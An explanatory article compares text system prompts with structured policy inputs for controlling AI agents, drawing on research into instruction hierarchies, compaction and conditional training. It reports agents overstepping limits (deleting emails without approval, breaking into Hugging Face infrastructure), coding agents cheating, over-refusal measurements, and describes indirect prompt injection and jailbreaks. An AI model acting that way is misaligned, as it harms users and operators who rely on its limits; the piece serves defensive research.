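# Structured policy inputs versus text system prompts for controlling AI agents

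## How an agent is given its policy

An AI agent is a program built around a language model, a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. The program connects the model to tools, so that its output can trigger actions such as looking up an order or moving money. The operator, whoever deploys the agent, has to set limits on what it does. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026) defines a policy as a specification of which actions and information flows the agent may carry out. Most operators today write their policies in ordinary language and put them in the system prompt, a block of instructions that software places before the conversation.

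A system prompt is one kind of policy input, meaning whatever an operator gives a model at run time to set what it should and should not do. Its rival is the structured policy input, which replaces free text with codes, fields or numbers whose meanings someone has fixed in advance. An online shop's refund agent makes a convenient case for comparing them. Its operator has three rules, and as a system prompt they might read:

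> Refund at most $200 without staff approval. Pay refunds only to the card the shop charged. Mention a delivery delay only if doing so would not mislead the customer.

### From text to hidden states

Suppose a customer writes that a $140 jacket has not arrived and asks for a refund. Software joins this message to the system prompt and splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes tokens as integers that index the model's vocabulary. The model has a table, called the embedding matrix, with one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry. It uses each token's integer to look up the matching row, which is the token's embedding.

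The embedding then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write each layer as two additions:

hidden state after layer *l* = hidden state after layer *l* − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

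A layer has several attention heads. For each token, a head scores that token's position and every earlier one, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, multiplies the hidden states at those positions by learned matrices, and takes their weighted sum. The feed-forward part works on each position alone, so only attention moves information between positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) shows formally. The hidden state at the last token of the customer's message can therefore hold some information about the jacket, the $140 and the $200 limit.

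After the final layer, one more matrix turns the last hidden state into a score for every vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The policy sentence about $200 affects the output through the same weighted sums as the sentence about the jacket, and how much it does so depends on the weights learned in training.

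### One stream for everything

A model by itself only outputs tokens. To turn it into an agent, software checks the output for a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format, such as "fetch this order". The software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a message for the user. The refund agent might look up the order, fetch the courier's tracking page and then call the payment tool. Bolin points out that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so a tracking page added at the second step is normally still in the prompt at the fifth.

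Codex also gives the model its policy in the prompt. A message near the start describes file permissions, network access, and when the model should ask the user before running a command. If the user changes those settings during a session, Codex usually appends a new message and leaves the old one in place, because an edit near the start would discard cached computation.

Chat windows show each message in its own box, but the model receives the messages as a single string of text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, gives an example in which the system message tells a chatbot to talk like a pirate and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat. The software joins the two messages, with markers to show where each begins. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) says the string also includes retrieved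 web pages and the model's own reasoning.

The markers name a role, and developers can use roles to give instructions different levels of authority, according to OpenAI's guide *Prompt engineering*. Bolin ranks the roles from highest to lowest as system, developer, user and assistant. In the scheme that Ye and colleagues describe, the model should treat tool output as information, never as instructions. But a model has to learn to respect these ranks, and its embeddings don't help. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, observe that an ordinary model gives a token the same embedding whether it occurs in an instruction or in a document. The word "refund" therefore starts out as the same row of numbers in the shop's policy and on the courier's page.

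Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source contains instructions that a model follows. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the ordinary interface. In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves the text somewhere the agent will later read it, and the user may not know about it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for* and argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. Under the definition in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), the text influences the agent although its source has no legitimate authority to direct the system. For example, a courier's page might contain a sentence ordering a refund to another card, even though the shop never authorized the courier to order refunds.

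Studies differ in which parties they assume are trustworthy. Xiang and colleagues trust the system prompt and the user, and assume that only the outside environment is partly compromised. This assumption suits a personal assistant better than a refund desk, where the user is a customer who could gain by bypassing a limit.

The tests usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves the goal. The goal also varies between tests, so equal rates can reflect different levels of danger. In their test of agents, Ye and colleagues count an attack as successful when the agent uploads a secret file to an outside server. Zverev and colleagues count one as successful when the model's output violates its original instruction, with each benchmark defining what counts as a violation.

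The attacker's effort matters at least as much. A static attack uses text written without regard to the defence under test, while an adaptive attack is optimised against that defence. Xiang and colleagues complain that the agent benchmarks they examined contain only static attacks, which can create a false sense of security. A low attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of attack was used.

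### Where a policy can enter

The system prompt enters at the very beginning, as text. Every other route skips some part of the journey from text to output.

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on sequences that began with control codes, fixed symbols that each stand for one kind of text. An ordinary model learns the probability of the next token given the earlier ones, *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁ … *xᵢ*₋₁). Theirs also conditioned on the code *c*, learning *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁ … *xᵢ*₋₁, *c*), so choosing a code at run time selects the matching behaviour. Training on examples labelled with a code or score is called conditional training.

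*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps an existing model frozen and trains fewer than ten vectors for each rule, which software then puts in front of the input. The paper calls these vectors control tokens, a name Hugging Face also uses for role markers, which are unrelated. A control token takes up a position in the input as a word does, but it doesn't correspond to any word, so a web page cannot contain one.

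A policy can also enter the model through a control channel separate from the text. The model in *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a second network, an encoder, that processes a set of features describing the text to be generated. The encoder's output feeds into the part of the model that generates text, but no information flows back to the encoder.

Software can also alter the model's hidden states directly. It adds a steering vector *v* at some layer, so that a hidden state *h* becomes *h* + *αv*, where the number *α* sets the strength of the steering.

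The last way to give an agent its policy is through its weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour. *HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gębala, 2026) describes the common kind, LoRA, which keeps the original weight matrix frozen and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, times a constant. If the original matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and the shorter side of *A* and *B* is 8, the adapter needs about 65,500 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

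Operators do not have to train an adapter for each policy. A hypernetwork is a network that outputs weights or steering vectors for another network, and the one in *Parametric Skills* (2026) turns a text description into LoRA weights in a single pass. An operator could then keep and edit the policy as text and generate the weights only when the agent needs them, an advantage that *vSFT* (2026) attributes to such systems in general. The policy is again written in prose, but customers and couriers cannot add to the text that the hypernetwork reads.

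| Where the policy enters | What the operator supplies | What the $200 limit might become |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Sentences in the system prompt | "Refund at most $200 without approval from staff" |
| Control code | A symbol familiar from training | A code that stood in front of examples obeying the limit |
| Learned control tokens | A few trained vectors ahead of the input | Vectors trained until the model declines larger refunds |
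| Separate control channel | Features for an encoder that text cannot alter | A feature for asking staff, switched on |
| Hidden states | A steering vector and a strength | A push towards caution about refunds |
| Weights | An adapter, trained or generated | Extra weights trained on the rule or generated from its wording |

As the last column shows, the formats differ in how well they preserve the figure of $200. A text prompt can include it directly. A steering vector has a direction and a strength but no obvious place for a dollar amount, and in Castillo and colleagues' channel each feature can only be on, off or absent. A policy vector, which is a list of numbers with one for each policy field, would keep the 200, but only a model trained to use such a list could act on it. The three non-text formats are all called "structured", but they differ more than the shared term suggests.

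A policy can also sit outside the model. Xiang and colleagues propose an architecture in which a separate policy enforcer checks every action before it takes effect. The policy can be a list of allow and deny rules or a short piece of code. If the shop's payment tool rejects any unapproved refund above $200, the limit holds whatever the model writes. Such a check is valuable, but it isn't a policy input because the model never receives it. It also covers only the actions that pass through it. For example, Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox confines the agent's own command-line tool but not tools from other suppliers, which must enforce their own limits.

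### What the policy says and who may give orders

A structured input can carry the policy's content, such as the $200 limit. It can also carry an authority label, a tag that software attaches outside the text to indicate how far the agent should follow instructions in that text. Content and authority labels serve different purposes, and much confusion comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about the other.

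ASIDE labels text by its source. The surrounding software already knows which text came from the operator and which came from a file or web page, and the model applies a fixed rotation to the embeddings of the file and web text. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) uses typed tags for the same purpose. Text that the software tags as an instruction is authoritative, and text that it tags as input is material to read, even if it is phrased as a command. Neither scheme has a field for a refund limit, so a shop that adopted one would still write its policy in English. The label would mark the courier's page as separate from that policy.

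Suppose a shop does the reverse, putting the limit in a policy vector and using no labels. The vector does not affect whether the agent treats a sentence on the courier's page as an instruction. If the sentence is a request for something the fields don't cover, such as a discount on the next purchase, the policy contains nothing to rule it out.

The literature does not always distinguish between specifying what a model should do and specifying whom it should obey. Castillo and colleagues describe their channel as a way of separating instructions from data, and discuss it alongside ASIDE under a single heading, although the channel carries content, namely features of the text that the model should write next. When a structured design resists injection, it helps to check which of the two it specifies, though a shop could well want both.

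### The refund policy as fields

Here are the shop's three rules again, as far as fields will take them:

```
refund_limit_usd:     200
above_limit:          needs_approval
refund_destination:   charged_card
mention_delay:        ?
```

The first two rules go in easily. Xiang and colleagues treat a policy as a test that each step of the agent's work either passes or fails, and for a refund the test is short:

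allowed = (amount ≤ 200 or approved) and destination = charged card

A customer who requests two $150 refunds on one order stays under the limit each time but receives $300 in total, so the operator must specify whether the limit applies to each payment or to the whole order. A field can record either choice. The test can also take earlier refunds into account, because Xiang and colleagues define it over the history of steps, not just the current one.

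The third rule is harder to express as a field, because whether mentioning a delay is misleading depends on the customer's situation. Suppose the courier's page lists the jacket as delayed, but the shop's records show that the warehouse has lost it. Mentioning a delay would suggest that the jacket is on its way. For another customer, whose parcel is merely late, the delay is the most useful thing the agent could mention. If `mention_delay` is true, the agent misleads the first customer, and if it is false, the second goes uninformed. The operator could add fields for lost parcels, parcels held at customs and so on, but each would settle only a case that somebody thought of beforehand. Xiang and colleagues describe the same problem with a request to summarise all "urgent" emails, where the meaning of "urgent" depends on the user and the context. The operator could also write `if_not_misleading`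 in the empty slot, but whatever applies it would still have to judge what would mislead this customer, just as it would with the English sentence.

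## The case for writing the policy in text

Suppose the shop decides to stop refunding gift cards. If its policy is a system prompt, someone can add "Do not refund gift cards", and the rule takes effect with the next customer. Nobody has to collect examples, train a vector or define a new field. The manager who wanted the rule can write it, and a lawyer or a new employee can read it later without special tools.

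Supporters of text also count on a capable model's ability to work out what a rule is for and apply it to cases the writer never considered. The shop's third rule, about when mentioning a delay would mislead, depends on this ability. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on a real assistant whose system prompt told it to write sales emails and stay off other topics. A user asked it for a cold email to Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, seeking help with cancelling an Apple TV subscription. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, declined because this wasn't a sales email. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, wrote the email. The prompt had no rule about subscriptions, so the model had to understand the assistant's purpose to respond correctly.

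### Ranking system, user and tool messages

A readable policy is of little use if a customer can cancel it by asking. Developers therefore train models to respect the ranking of roles, an approach that Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024 as the instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, use the order system, developer, user, tool. They define the correct behaviour with sets. *B*₀ contains every possible response, and *Cᵢ* contains the responses that satisfy role *i*, counting down from the top:

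*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ ∩ *Cᵢ* if any response is in both sets; otherwise *Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁

The refund agent's system message rules out unapproved refunds above $200. If a customer asks for a reply in French, some responses satisfy both messages, so the agent should reply in French. If the customer demands an unapproved $300 refund, no response satisfies both, so the agent should disregard the demand. The formula is cruder than what developers want. If a customer asked for French and $300 in one message, the formula would discard both requests, although Guo and colleagues explain that the model should ignore only the conflicting instruction.

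The training data consist of small tasks that a program can grade. Each task has a high-priority instruction, such as including the word "kiwi" in the response, and a blank for a lower-priority message. A second model fills the blank with a message meant to make the model being trained break the instruction, and revises it after seeing the response. The model being trained then produces several responses, a short Python program passes or fails each one, and reinforcement learning makes passing responses more likely. The tasks are kept easy so that failures reflect a problem with ranking instructions rather than with a skill such as arithmetic.

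A model could pass many of these tests by refusing everything. Some tasks therefore contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, such as asking for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. Without those tasks, the trained model's average score for avoiding needless refusals was 0.83 instead of 0.95.

Training GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on the full set raised its average score across 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%. But its score on one test of conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86, and a measure of how much users like the model's style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

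Even a well-trained ranking of instructions can fail in an unfamiliar setting. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure during an evaluation. Some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

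### What developers put in writing

OpenAI sets out its ranking of roles in the Model Spec, a public document in ordinary language about how its models should behave. Its researchers also test whether models can follow a policy given only as text. Guo and colleagues wrote a safety specification for each category of disallowed content, such as harassment or personal data, and put it in the system message. After GPT-5-Mini was trained to follow the role ranking, its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and it remained about as helpful. The training used simple tasks about kiwis and passwords, so the result supports the claim that a model can apply a written policy well beyond its training examples.

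The same researchers wrote out the hierarchy in English for a second model that checks the first one's responses. They included a rule that if two instructions have the same authority, the later one takes precedence. Such a rule suits Codex, which leaves outdated permission messages in the prompt.

Company policy prompts in real applications can already reach about 50,000 tokens, according to *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Illinois and Amazon. Prompts for public chat assistants are simpler. Mu and colleagues collected them from OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat and found an average of 5.1 guardrails per prompt, defined as rules that a response clearly passes or fails.

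Some settings look structured to the operator but reach the model as text. One is reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Operators usually choose from a few levels, such as low, medium or high. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the choice becomes a line in the system message, such as "Reasoning: high", and the models are trained to reason for longer after that line. The line is in effect a control code written in English, so the two designs are less distinct than they seem.

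### Following the text when nobody attacks

Prompt injection is one reason text policies fail, but models also break them in ordinary use. In 2025, Mu and colleagues built a benchmark called RealGuardrails to measure this. It uses 14 system prompts based on real assistants. In 239 handwritten cases, the user's message either fits the system prompt or plainly conflicts with it, without any tricks aimed at language models. About half of these cases add a list of banned words. Another 504 cases include 5, 10 or 20 worked examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, to distract the model. GPT-4o graded the responses and agreed with the researchers on 94% of a sample of 134.

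| Model | Handwritten cases passed | Distractor cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.3% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.2% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.9% | 69.0% |
| o3-mini | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 82% | 88% |
| GPT-5-Mini after hierarchy training | 89% | 95% |

The first four rows are the 2025 results. The last two are from Guo and colleagues (March 2026), who adapted some of the outside benchmarks they used, so the rows may not be strictly comparable. Distraction seems to have become a smaller problem. But GPT-5-Mini did no better on the handwritten cases than o3-mini had a year earlier, and even after the extra training it failed about one in nine. GPT-5-Mini is a small model, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

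The number of rules matters too. Mu and colleagues added between 1 and 20 rules like "if this happens, output that" to the prompt of an adventure game. The users were cooperative and the conversations were short. The models could follow a few rules, but every model's pass rate approached zero as the number of rules grew.

Nested conditions cause similar trouble. Liu and colleagues generated artificial company policies in which the agent had to work through if-else rules to find each value it needed. With five tasks in the policy, the open model Qwen3-32B succeeded 82% of the time when the rules were one level deep and 53% when they were three levels deep. With twelve tasks, its success rate fell from 71% to 11%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, fell from 75% to 6% with five tasks. By this measure, the shop's refund limit would be easy to follow, but an airline's baggage rules might not be.

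### When a rule drops out of the conversation

An agent that works for hours can fill its context window, the most text the model can take in at once. The surrounding software then usually performs compaction, in which it asks a model to summarise the work so far, discards the history and continues from the summary. If a rule appears only in the discarded history, the agent loses it unless the summary repeats it.

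*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models with rules such as a ban on purchases above $100. Each session ended with a request that the rule forbade. No model broke a rule that was still in its context, but the violation rate was 30% after the context was compacted into a summary. For the $100 limit alone, the rate rose by 43 percentage points. In a smaller group of five models, the violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it didn't.

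The effect of compaction on a rule depends greatly on where the operator puts the rule. Software commonly keeps the system message intact during compaction, and Chen found no increase in violations for rules placed there. Violations of the same rules rose by 50 points when the rules were a standing instruction from the user, 45 when they were an entry in the agent's memory, and 33 when they were the output of a tool. A policy vector would also survive compaction, because software could supply it afresh each time, but this gives it no advantage over text in the system message. Compaction is riskier for rules that arrive later, including permissions that someone changes during a session.

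Users' own instructions often disappear when compaction replaces a conversation with a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. Across the wider tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such constraints on average. When the researchers had a separate program extract the constraints and attach them to each summary, more than 90% were kept.

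Stronger models lose rules too. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave coding agents three rules against cheating in the first user message. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, although the summarising model was explicitly asked to include constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build but about 36% of those about how to work or what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a summarising model keeps what is needed to continue the task, and the prohibitions aren't needed for that.

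An agent that loses a rule does not always break it. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) also found that rules in protected system messages survived, while rules in ordinary history could vanish or weaken. Yet in its separate test of behaviour, the agent made no unsafe proposals in 90 attempts. In Salle and colleagues' runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so the missing rules cannot explain why it started. Chen's higher rates come from sessions designed to end with a forbidden request, so they show what happens when the missing rule is needed.

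Summaries can also add rules. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) compared agents' summaries with a record of what each agent was allowed to do. One small open model invented a restriction in 1.2% of its summaries and a permission in 0.1%. For another, the figures were 2.4% and 1.3%. In one case a manager had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval. When Chu replaced false permissions with neutral text, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. In a later set of 48 runs they fell less, from 17 to 11.

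Part of the problem came from a vague sentence in the system prompt, "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with a sentence saying where approval requirements come from, and the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% on one set of tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on another. Agents still asked for the approvals they needed.

Developers are also adding some structure to the summaries. The computer-use agent in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) organises its summaries under headings such as goals, constraints and unfinished work, but still writes each rule in words.

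### Moving a long policy into the weights

Sending 50,000 tokens of policy with every request is expensive, so Liu and colleagues tried to train the policy into the model and leave only a short identifier for it in the prompt. They had a language model sort the policy's statements into facts, rules of behaviour, simple conditions and complex conditions. It then wrote paraphrases and question-answer pairs for the facts, model responses for the rules of behaviour, and many scenarios in which the agent had to apply the complex conditions. The researchers trained the agent's model on this material, then on up to 30,000 worked examples of complete tasks.

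This shortened the prompt by up to 97.3% on the artificial policies. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-32B, with the full 30,000 examples and five tasks in the policy. For questions about the policy, the figures are average scores from a language model, rescaled to a 0–1 scale.

| Test | Policy in the prompt | Policy in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rules one level deep | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Rules two levels deep | 0.62 | 0.57 |
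| Rules three levels deep | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| New text overrides part of the policy | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| New text replaces the policy | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Questions about the policy | 0.76 | 0.13 |

Complex conditions were the hardest to learn. Ordinary fine-tuning on the worked examples alone scored 0.78 at one level of rules, nearly matching the prompt, but only 0.36 at three levels. The invented scenarios helped most when examples were scarce. With 1,000 examples, removing the scenarios cut the three-level score from 0.16 to 0.09. An older model, Qwen2.5-32B, could barely use the policy in its prompt and scored 0.01 at three levels, but training raised this to 0.85. On τ-bench, a more realistic customer service test, the input shrank less, by 34.8%, and Qwen3-32B's success rate rose slightly, from 27.0% to 28.7%.

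The results in the bottom half of the table favour text. A shop that had trained its policy into the model could not rely on changing a rule by adding a sentence, because the model would often keep following the old rule. The model also became worse at answering questions about its policy as the number of worked examples grew. Training a policy into the model may therefore suit stable rules that a company uses millions of times, but it gives up much of what makes text attractive.

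### Answers to the charge of unreliability

Supporters of text can point out that training keeps improving and does not have to resemble the final use. Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA and Berkeley noticed that existing hierarchy datasets lacked cases in which two messages demand entirely different tasks, so they made 9,544 of them. In one, the system message tells the model to wrap the user's message in tags, while the user tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. Few operators would ever need this, but training on such cases improved two small models on four benchmarks that included rule-following and tool use. The ratio of performance with conflicting messages to performance without them rose by 34.3 percentage points for one model and 19.4 for the other. The researchers did not test adaptive attacks.

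Some methods improve how well a model follows its system prompt without changing the model's weights. In *SyRuP*, Kim, Kang and Kim (2026) trained a small add-on that scores each likely next token by how well it fits the system prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of the three models they tested, the average grade for following the prompt rose from 3.91 to 4.32 out of 5.

Operators can also put fewer rules in the prompt. The adventure-game test suggests that each extra rule makes the others harder to follow, so a shop could let its payment tool enforce the $200 limit and keep the prompt for rules that need judgement. Repeating the policy is less promising. Guo and colleagues found that restating the higher-ranked instruction after the user's message helped the original GPT-5-Mini, but after hierarchy training such additions helped little and sometimes did harm.

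Finally, a model can reason about the policy before it acts. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained models to consider how the system and user messages relate before answering, using both pairs that agree and pairs that conflict. The RealGuardrails results partly support this approach. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, beat V3, which shares its base model, by 21 points on the distractor cases but scored slightly lower on the handwritten ones. Mu and colleagues suspect that reasoning helps a model find the relevant rule in a long conversation more than it helps settle a conflict. Reasoning can also introduce errors. In one set of Chu's tasks, most of the invented restrictions came after the agent wrongly reasoned that an ordinary action needed approval.

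## The case for control codes and learned control tokens

A rule in a system prompt works only if the model interprets the sentence correctly each time. Conditional training leaves less to interpretation, because the model learns from labelled examples what each code stands for. The shop could teach its refund rules this way in four steps:

1. A program checks the shop's old refund conversations and labels each one as compliant or non-compliant.
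2. The program puts a code for the label in front of each conversation.
3. The shop trains a model to predict every conversation token by token, with the code as part of the input.
4. At run time, software starts every input with the "compliant" code.

The training in step 3 minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁ … *xᵢ*₋₁, *c*)

The loss is small when the model gives each actual next token a high probability. The model learns *p*(*x* | *c*), the probability of a whole text *x* given the code *c*.

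It may seem odd to train on the bad conversations at all. Suppose that staff broke the rules in one old conversation out of ten. A model trained without codes would learn the mixture:

*p*(*x*) = 0.9 × *p*(*x* | compliant) + 0.1 × *p*(*x* | non-compliant)

Without codes, the model would therefore break the rules about a tenth of the time. Codes let it learn the good and bad conversations separately, and the shop's software never sends the code for the bad ones. Deleting the bad conversations would also work, but they contain useful material, such as product names and the ways customers describe a problem.

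A code means whatever its training examples had in common. If the shop raises its limit from $200 to $250, the "compliant" code still stands for conversations that kept to $200, until someone relabels the data and retrains the model.

### From kinds of text to good and bad text

The model that Keskar and colleagues built at Salesforce in 2019 had 1.63 billion parameters and about 50 codes. Labeling the 140 GB of training text took little work because each document's code came from its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or an individual Reddit forum. Given the words "A knife" and the code for horror, the model continued with a scream and a spider. With the code for reviews, it wrote that the knife did its job well and rated it 4.0.

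Some codes could be combined. The researchers could set a review's star rating with a second code, and they got coherent text by mixing a diet forum's code with translation codes. They also used the addresses of many web pages as codes, so an invented address could specify a topic or a date. The evidence for these combinations is sample texts, which show that a mixture can work but not how often it does.

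These codes described where a text came from. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used codes to mark whether a text was acceptable, and did so during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They scored every sentence automatically, then put a "good" tag before sentences that reached a threshold and a "bad" tag before the rest. To generate text, they started the model with the "good" tag. They found that tagging each sentence worked much better than tagging whole documents.

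They tried this on three problems: offensive language, personal information and badly formatted Python code. For offensive language, they measured the average probability, according to a classifier, that the model's output was toxic. This was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with the tags. Discarding the bad documents also worked well, but it noticeably weakened the model on two of the three problems. The tagged model was slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, but it lost some ability to write working code.

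Tagging worked better when it started earlier. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 when the tags were present throughout pretraining, 0.0018 when they were introduced halfway through, and 0.0023 when they were used only for the last tenth. This is a problem for operators, who normally receive a finished model and cannot repeat its pretraining. Tagging all the data may be unnecessary, however. Korbak and colleagues mention later work on Google's PaLM 2 that got good results on toxicity with tags in only a fraction of the data.

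The tags also reduced the effect of attacks without stopping them. In ten rounds of adaptive attacks, the tagged models' scores for toxicity and personal information stayed up to ten times lower than those of the ordinary models, but the scores were still rising in the tenth round. All of these models had 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the benefit would be in a modern agent.

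### From tags to adjustable settings

Two tags can separate acceptable from unacceptable text, but they can't specify how much humour a response should have. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the tags with a list of seven scores from 0 to 9, for attributes including quality, helpfulness, toxicity and humour. An operator could write "humor:9" or "toxicity:0" in the list and change the scores for the next conversation.

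The NVIDIA researchers first trained a predictor on 48,800 conversations that people had rated, then used it to score 348,600 unrated conversations. They trained a second model to write each response given the prompt and the scores. Finally, they had this model generate new responses with quality set to 9, scored those responses with the predictor, and trained the model again on the responses and their predicted scores.

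The labels accounted for most of the improvement. GPT-4 graded the models on 80 prompts, and the scores here are percentages of the total for ChatGPT 3.5, then a leading chatbot. A model trained on the rated conversations without their labels scored 79.7%. Adding the human labels raised this to 96.2%, and the complete method scored 104.2%. Twelve human judges also preferred the model trained with the complete method to ChatGPT 3.5, with an expected win rate of 59%.

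The scores were less impressive as a way to control behaviour. On 100 provocative prompts, raising the toxicity setting from 0 to 9 increased the average toxicity of the responses only from 0.063 to 0.104. The humour setting had an uneven effect. With humour at 6 or lower, the model replied to a request for a joke that it didn't know any, but at 9 it told one.

*HelpSteer2* (2024) attributes this weakness partly to the original training, which did not explicitly make responses match the requested scores. A second version, SteerLM 2.0, generates several responses to each prompt and trains the model towards those that best match the request. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) also reports that its reimplementation of SteerLM drifted far from the starting model and produced text with very high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns it low probability.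 Researchers have nevertheless continued to use the format. In 2026, Castillo and colleagues trained a model on a SteerLM-style list as a comparison for their separate control channel.

Other researchers let the operator set how much each goal matters. Suppose one reward measures how helpful a response is and another measures how cautious it is. The training then uses their weighted sum:

*R* = *w*₁ × *R*(helpful) + *w*₂ × *R*(cautious)

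The model receives the weights as input and trains on many combinations of them, so an operator can pick a new balance at run time. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, tested a model of this kind on two sets of summarisation tasks. For the same performance on one goal, it did better on the other than existing methods did. (In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the model's own behaviour, so the title does not refer to an operator's rules.)

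The weights can enter the model in several ways. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), Rewards-in-Context writes them into the prompt, Panacea builds them into an adapter, and Conditional Language Policy feeds them into the attention layers. The paper adapts these mechanisms so that an operator can choose how sensitive a model is to risk. *One Model for All* (2026) and *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) also aim for models that an operator can steer among several objectives.

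Weights are a problem for the refund agent because they express a trade-off. A higher weight on caution would make large refunds rarer, but no weight corresponds to a limit of $200. A customer with a good enough story might still persuade the agent to refund more.

### One model with three behaviours

Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) used conditional training to switch a chat model between ways of handling dangerous requests. Their paper, *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, appeared at the AAAI 2026 conference. The researchers, from the Beijing company Qiyuan Tech, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on three behaviours: responding safely and constructively, refusing, and responding without safety limits. The company's own testers can use the third behaviour to look for weaknesses.

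Each behaviour has a code, which the paper calls a magic token, made up of eight random characters in the system prompt. Software can change the code from one request to the next, so a moderation filter could, for example, switch the model to refusing whenever the filter flags a message.

The researchers used Qwen3-8B to write the training data and did not need a stronger model. They gave it a written safety policy with 14 categories of risk and had it write all three kinds of response to each prompt, which produced 10,977 English examples of each behaviour. They used every example twice, once with the model's reasoning and once without it, and mixed in 39,792 ordinary chat examples to keep the model fluent. A Chinese version had 16,521 examples of each behaviour and 20,000 of ordinary chat.

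The loss is the usual one for conditional training, with the response *y* to a prompt *x* depending on the behaviour *b*:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*, *b*)

To test the result, the researchers used an in-house classifier that gave 0 points for an unsafe response, 1 for a refusal and 2 for a safe response that still did something useful. They then rescaled the total to 100. The classifier agreed with human reviewers on 97.5% of 2,540 samples. The table shows scores on 1,000 ordinary risky prompts in English and on 1,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

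| Model | Ordinary risky prompts | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before the training | 89.6 | 69.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters | 97.4 | 75.6 |
| Trained on the constructive responses only | 99.0 | 91.4 |
| The same, then trained on preferences | 99.6 | 97.8 |
| Trained on all three behaviours, constructive code | 99.7 | 95.5 |

Across the English and Chinese tests, the researchers reported an average drop under attack of 3.8% for their method and 21.5% for the open models they compared it with. But the third row of the table makes it less clear how much credit the codes deserve. A model with no codes, trained only on the constructive responses, made most of the gain, and further training on pairs of better and worse responses took it past the model with codes. Learning the three behaviours together did improve results on the jailbreaks by about four points, and it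 took one stage of training instead of two. The main benefit of the codes is that one model can do three jobs. The jailbreaks came from a fixed collection, so the results do not cover adaptive attacks.

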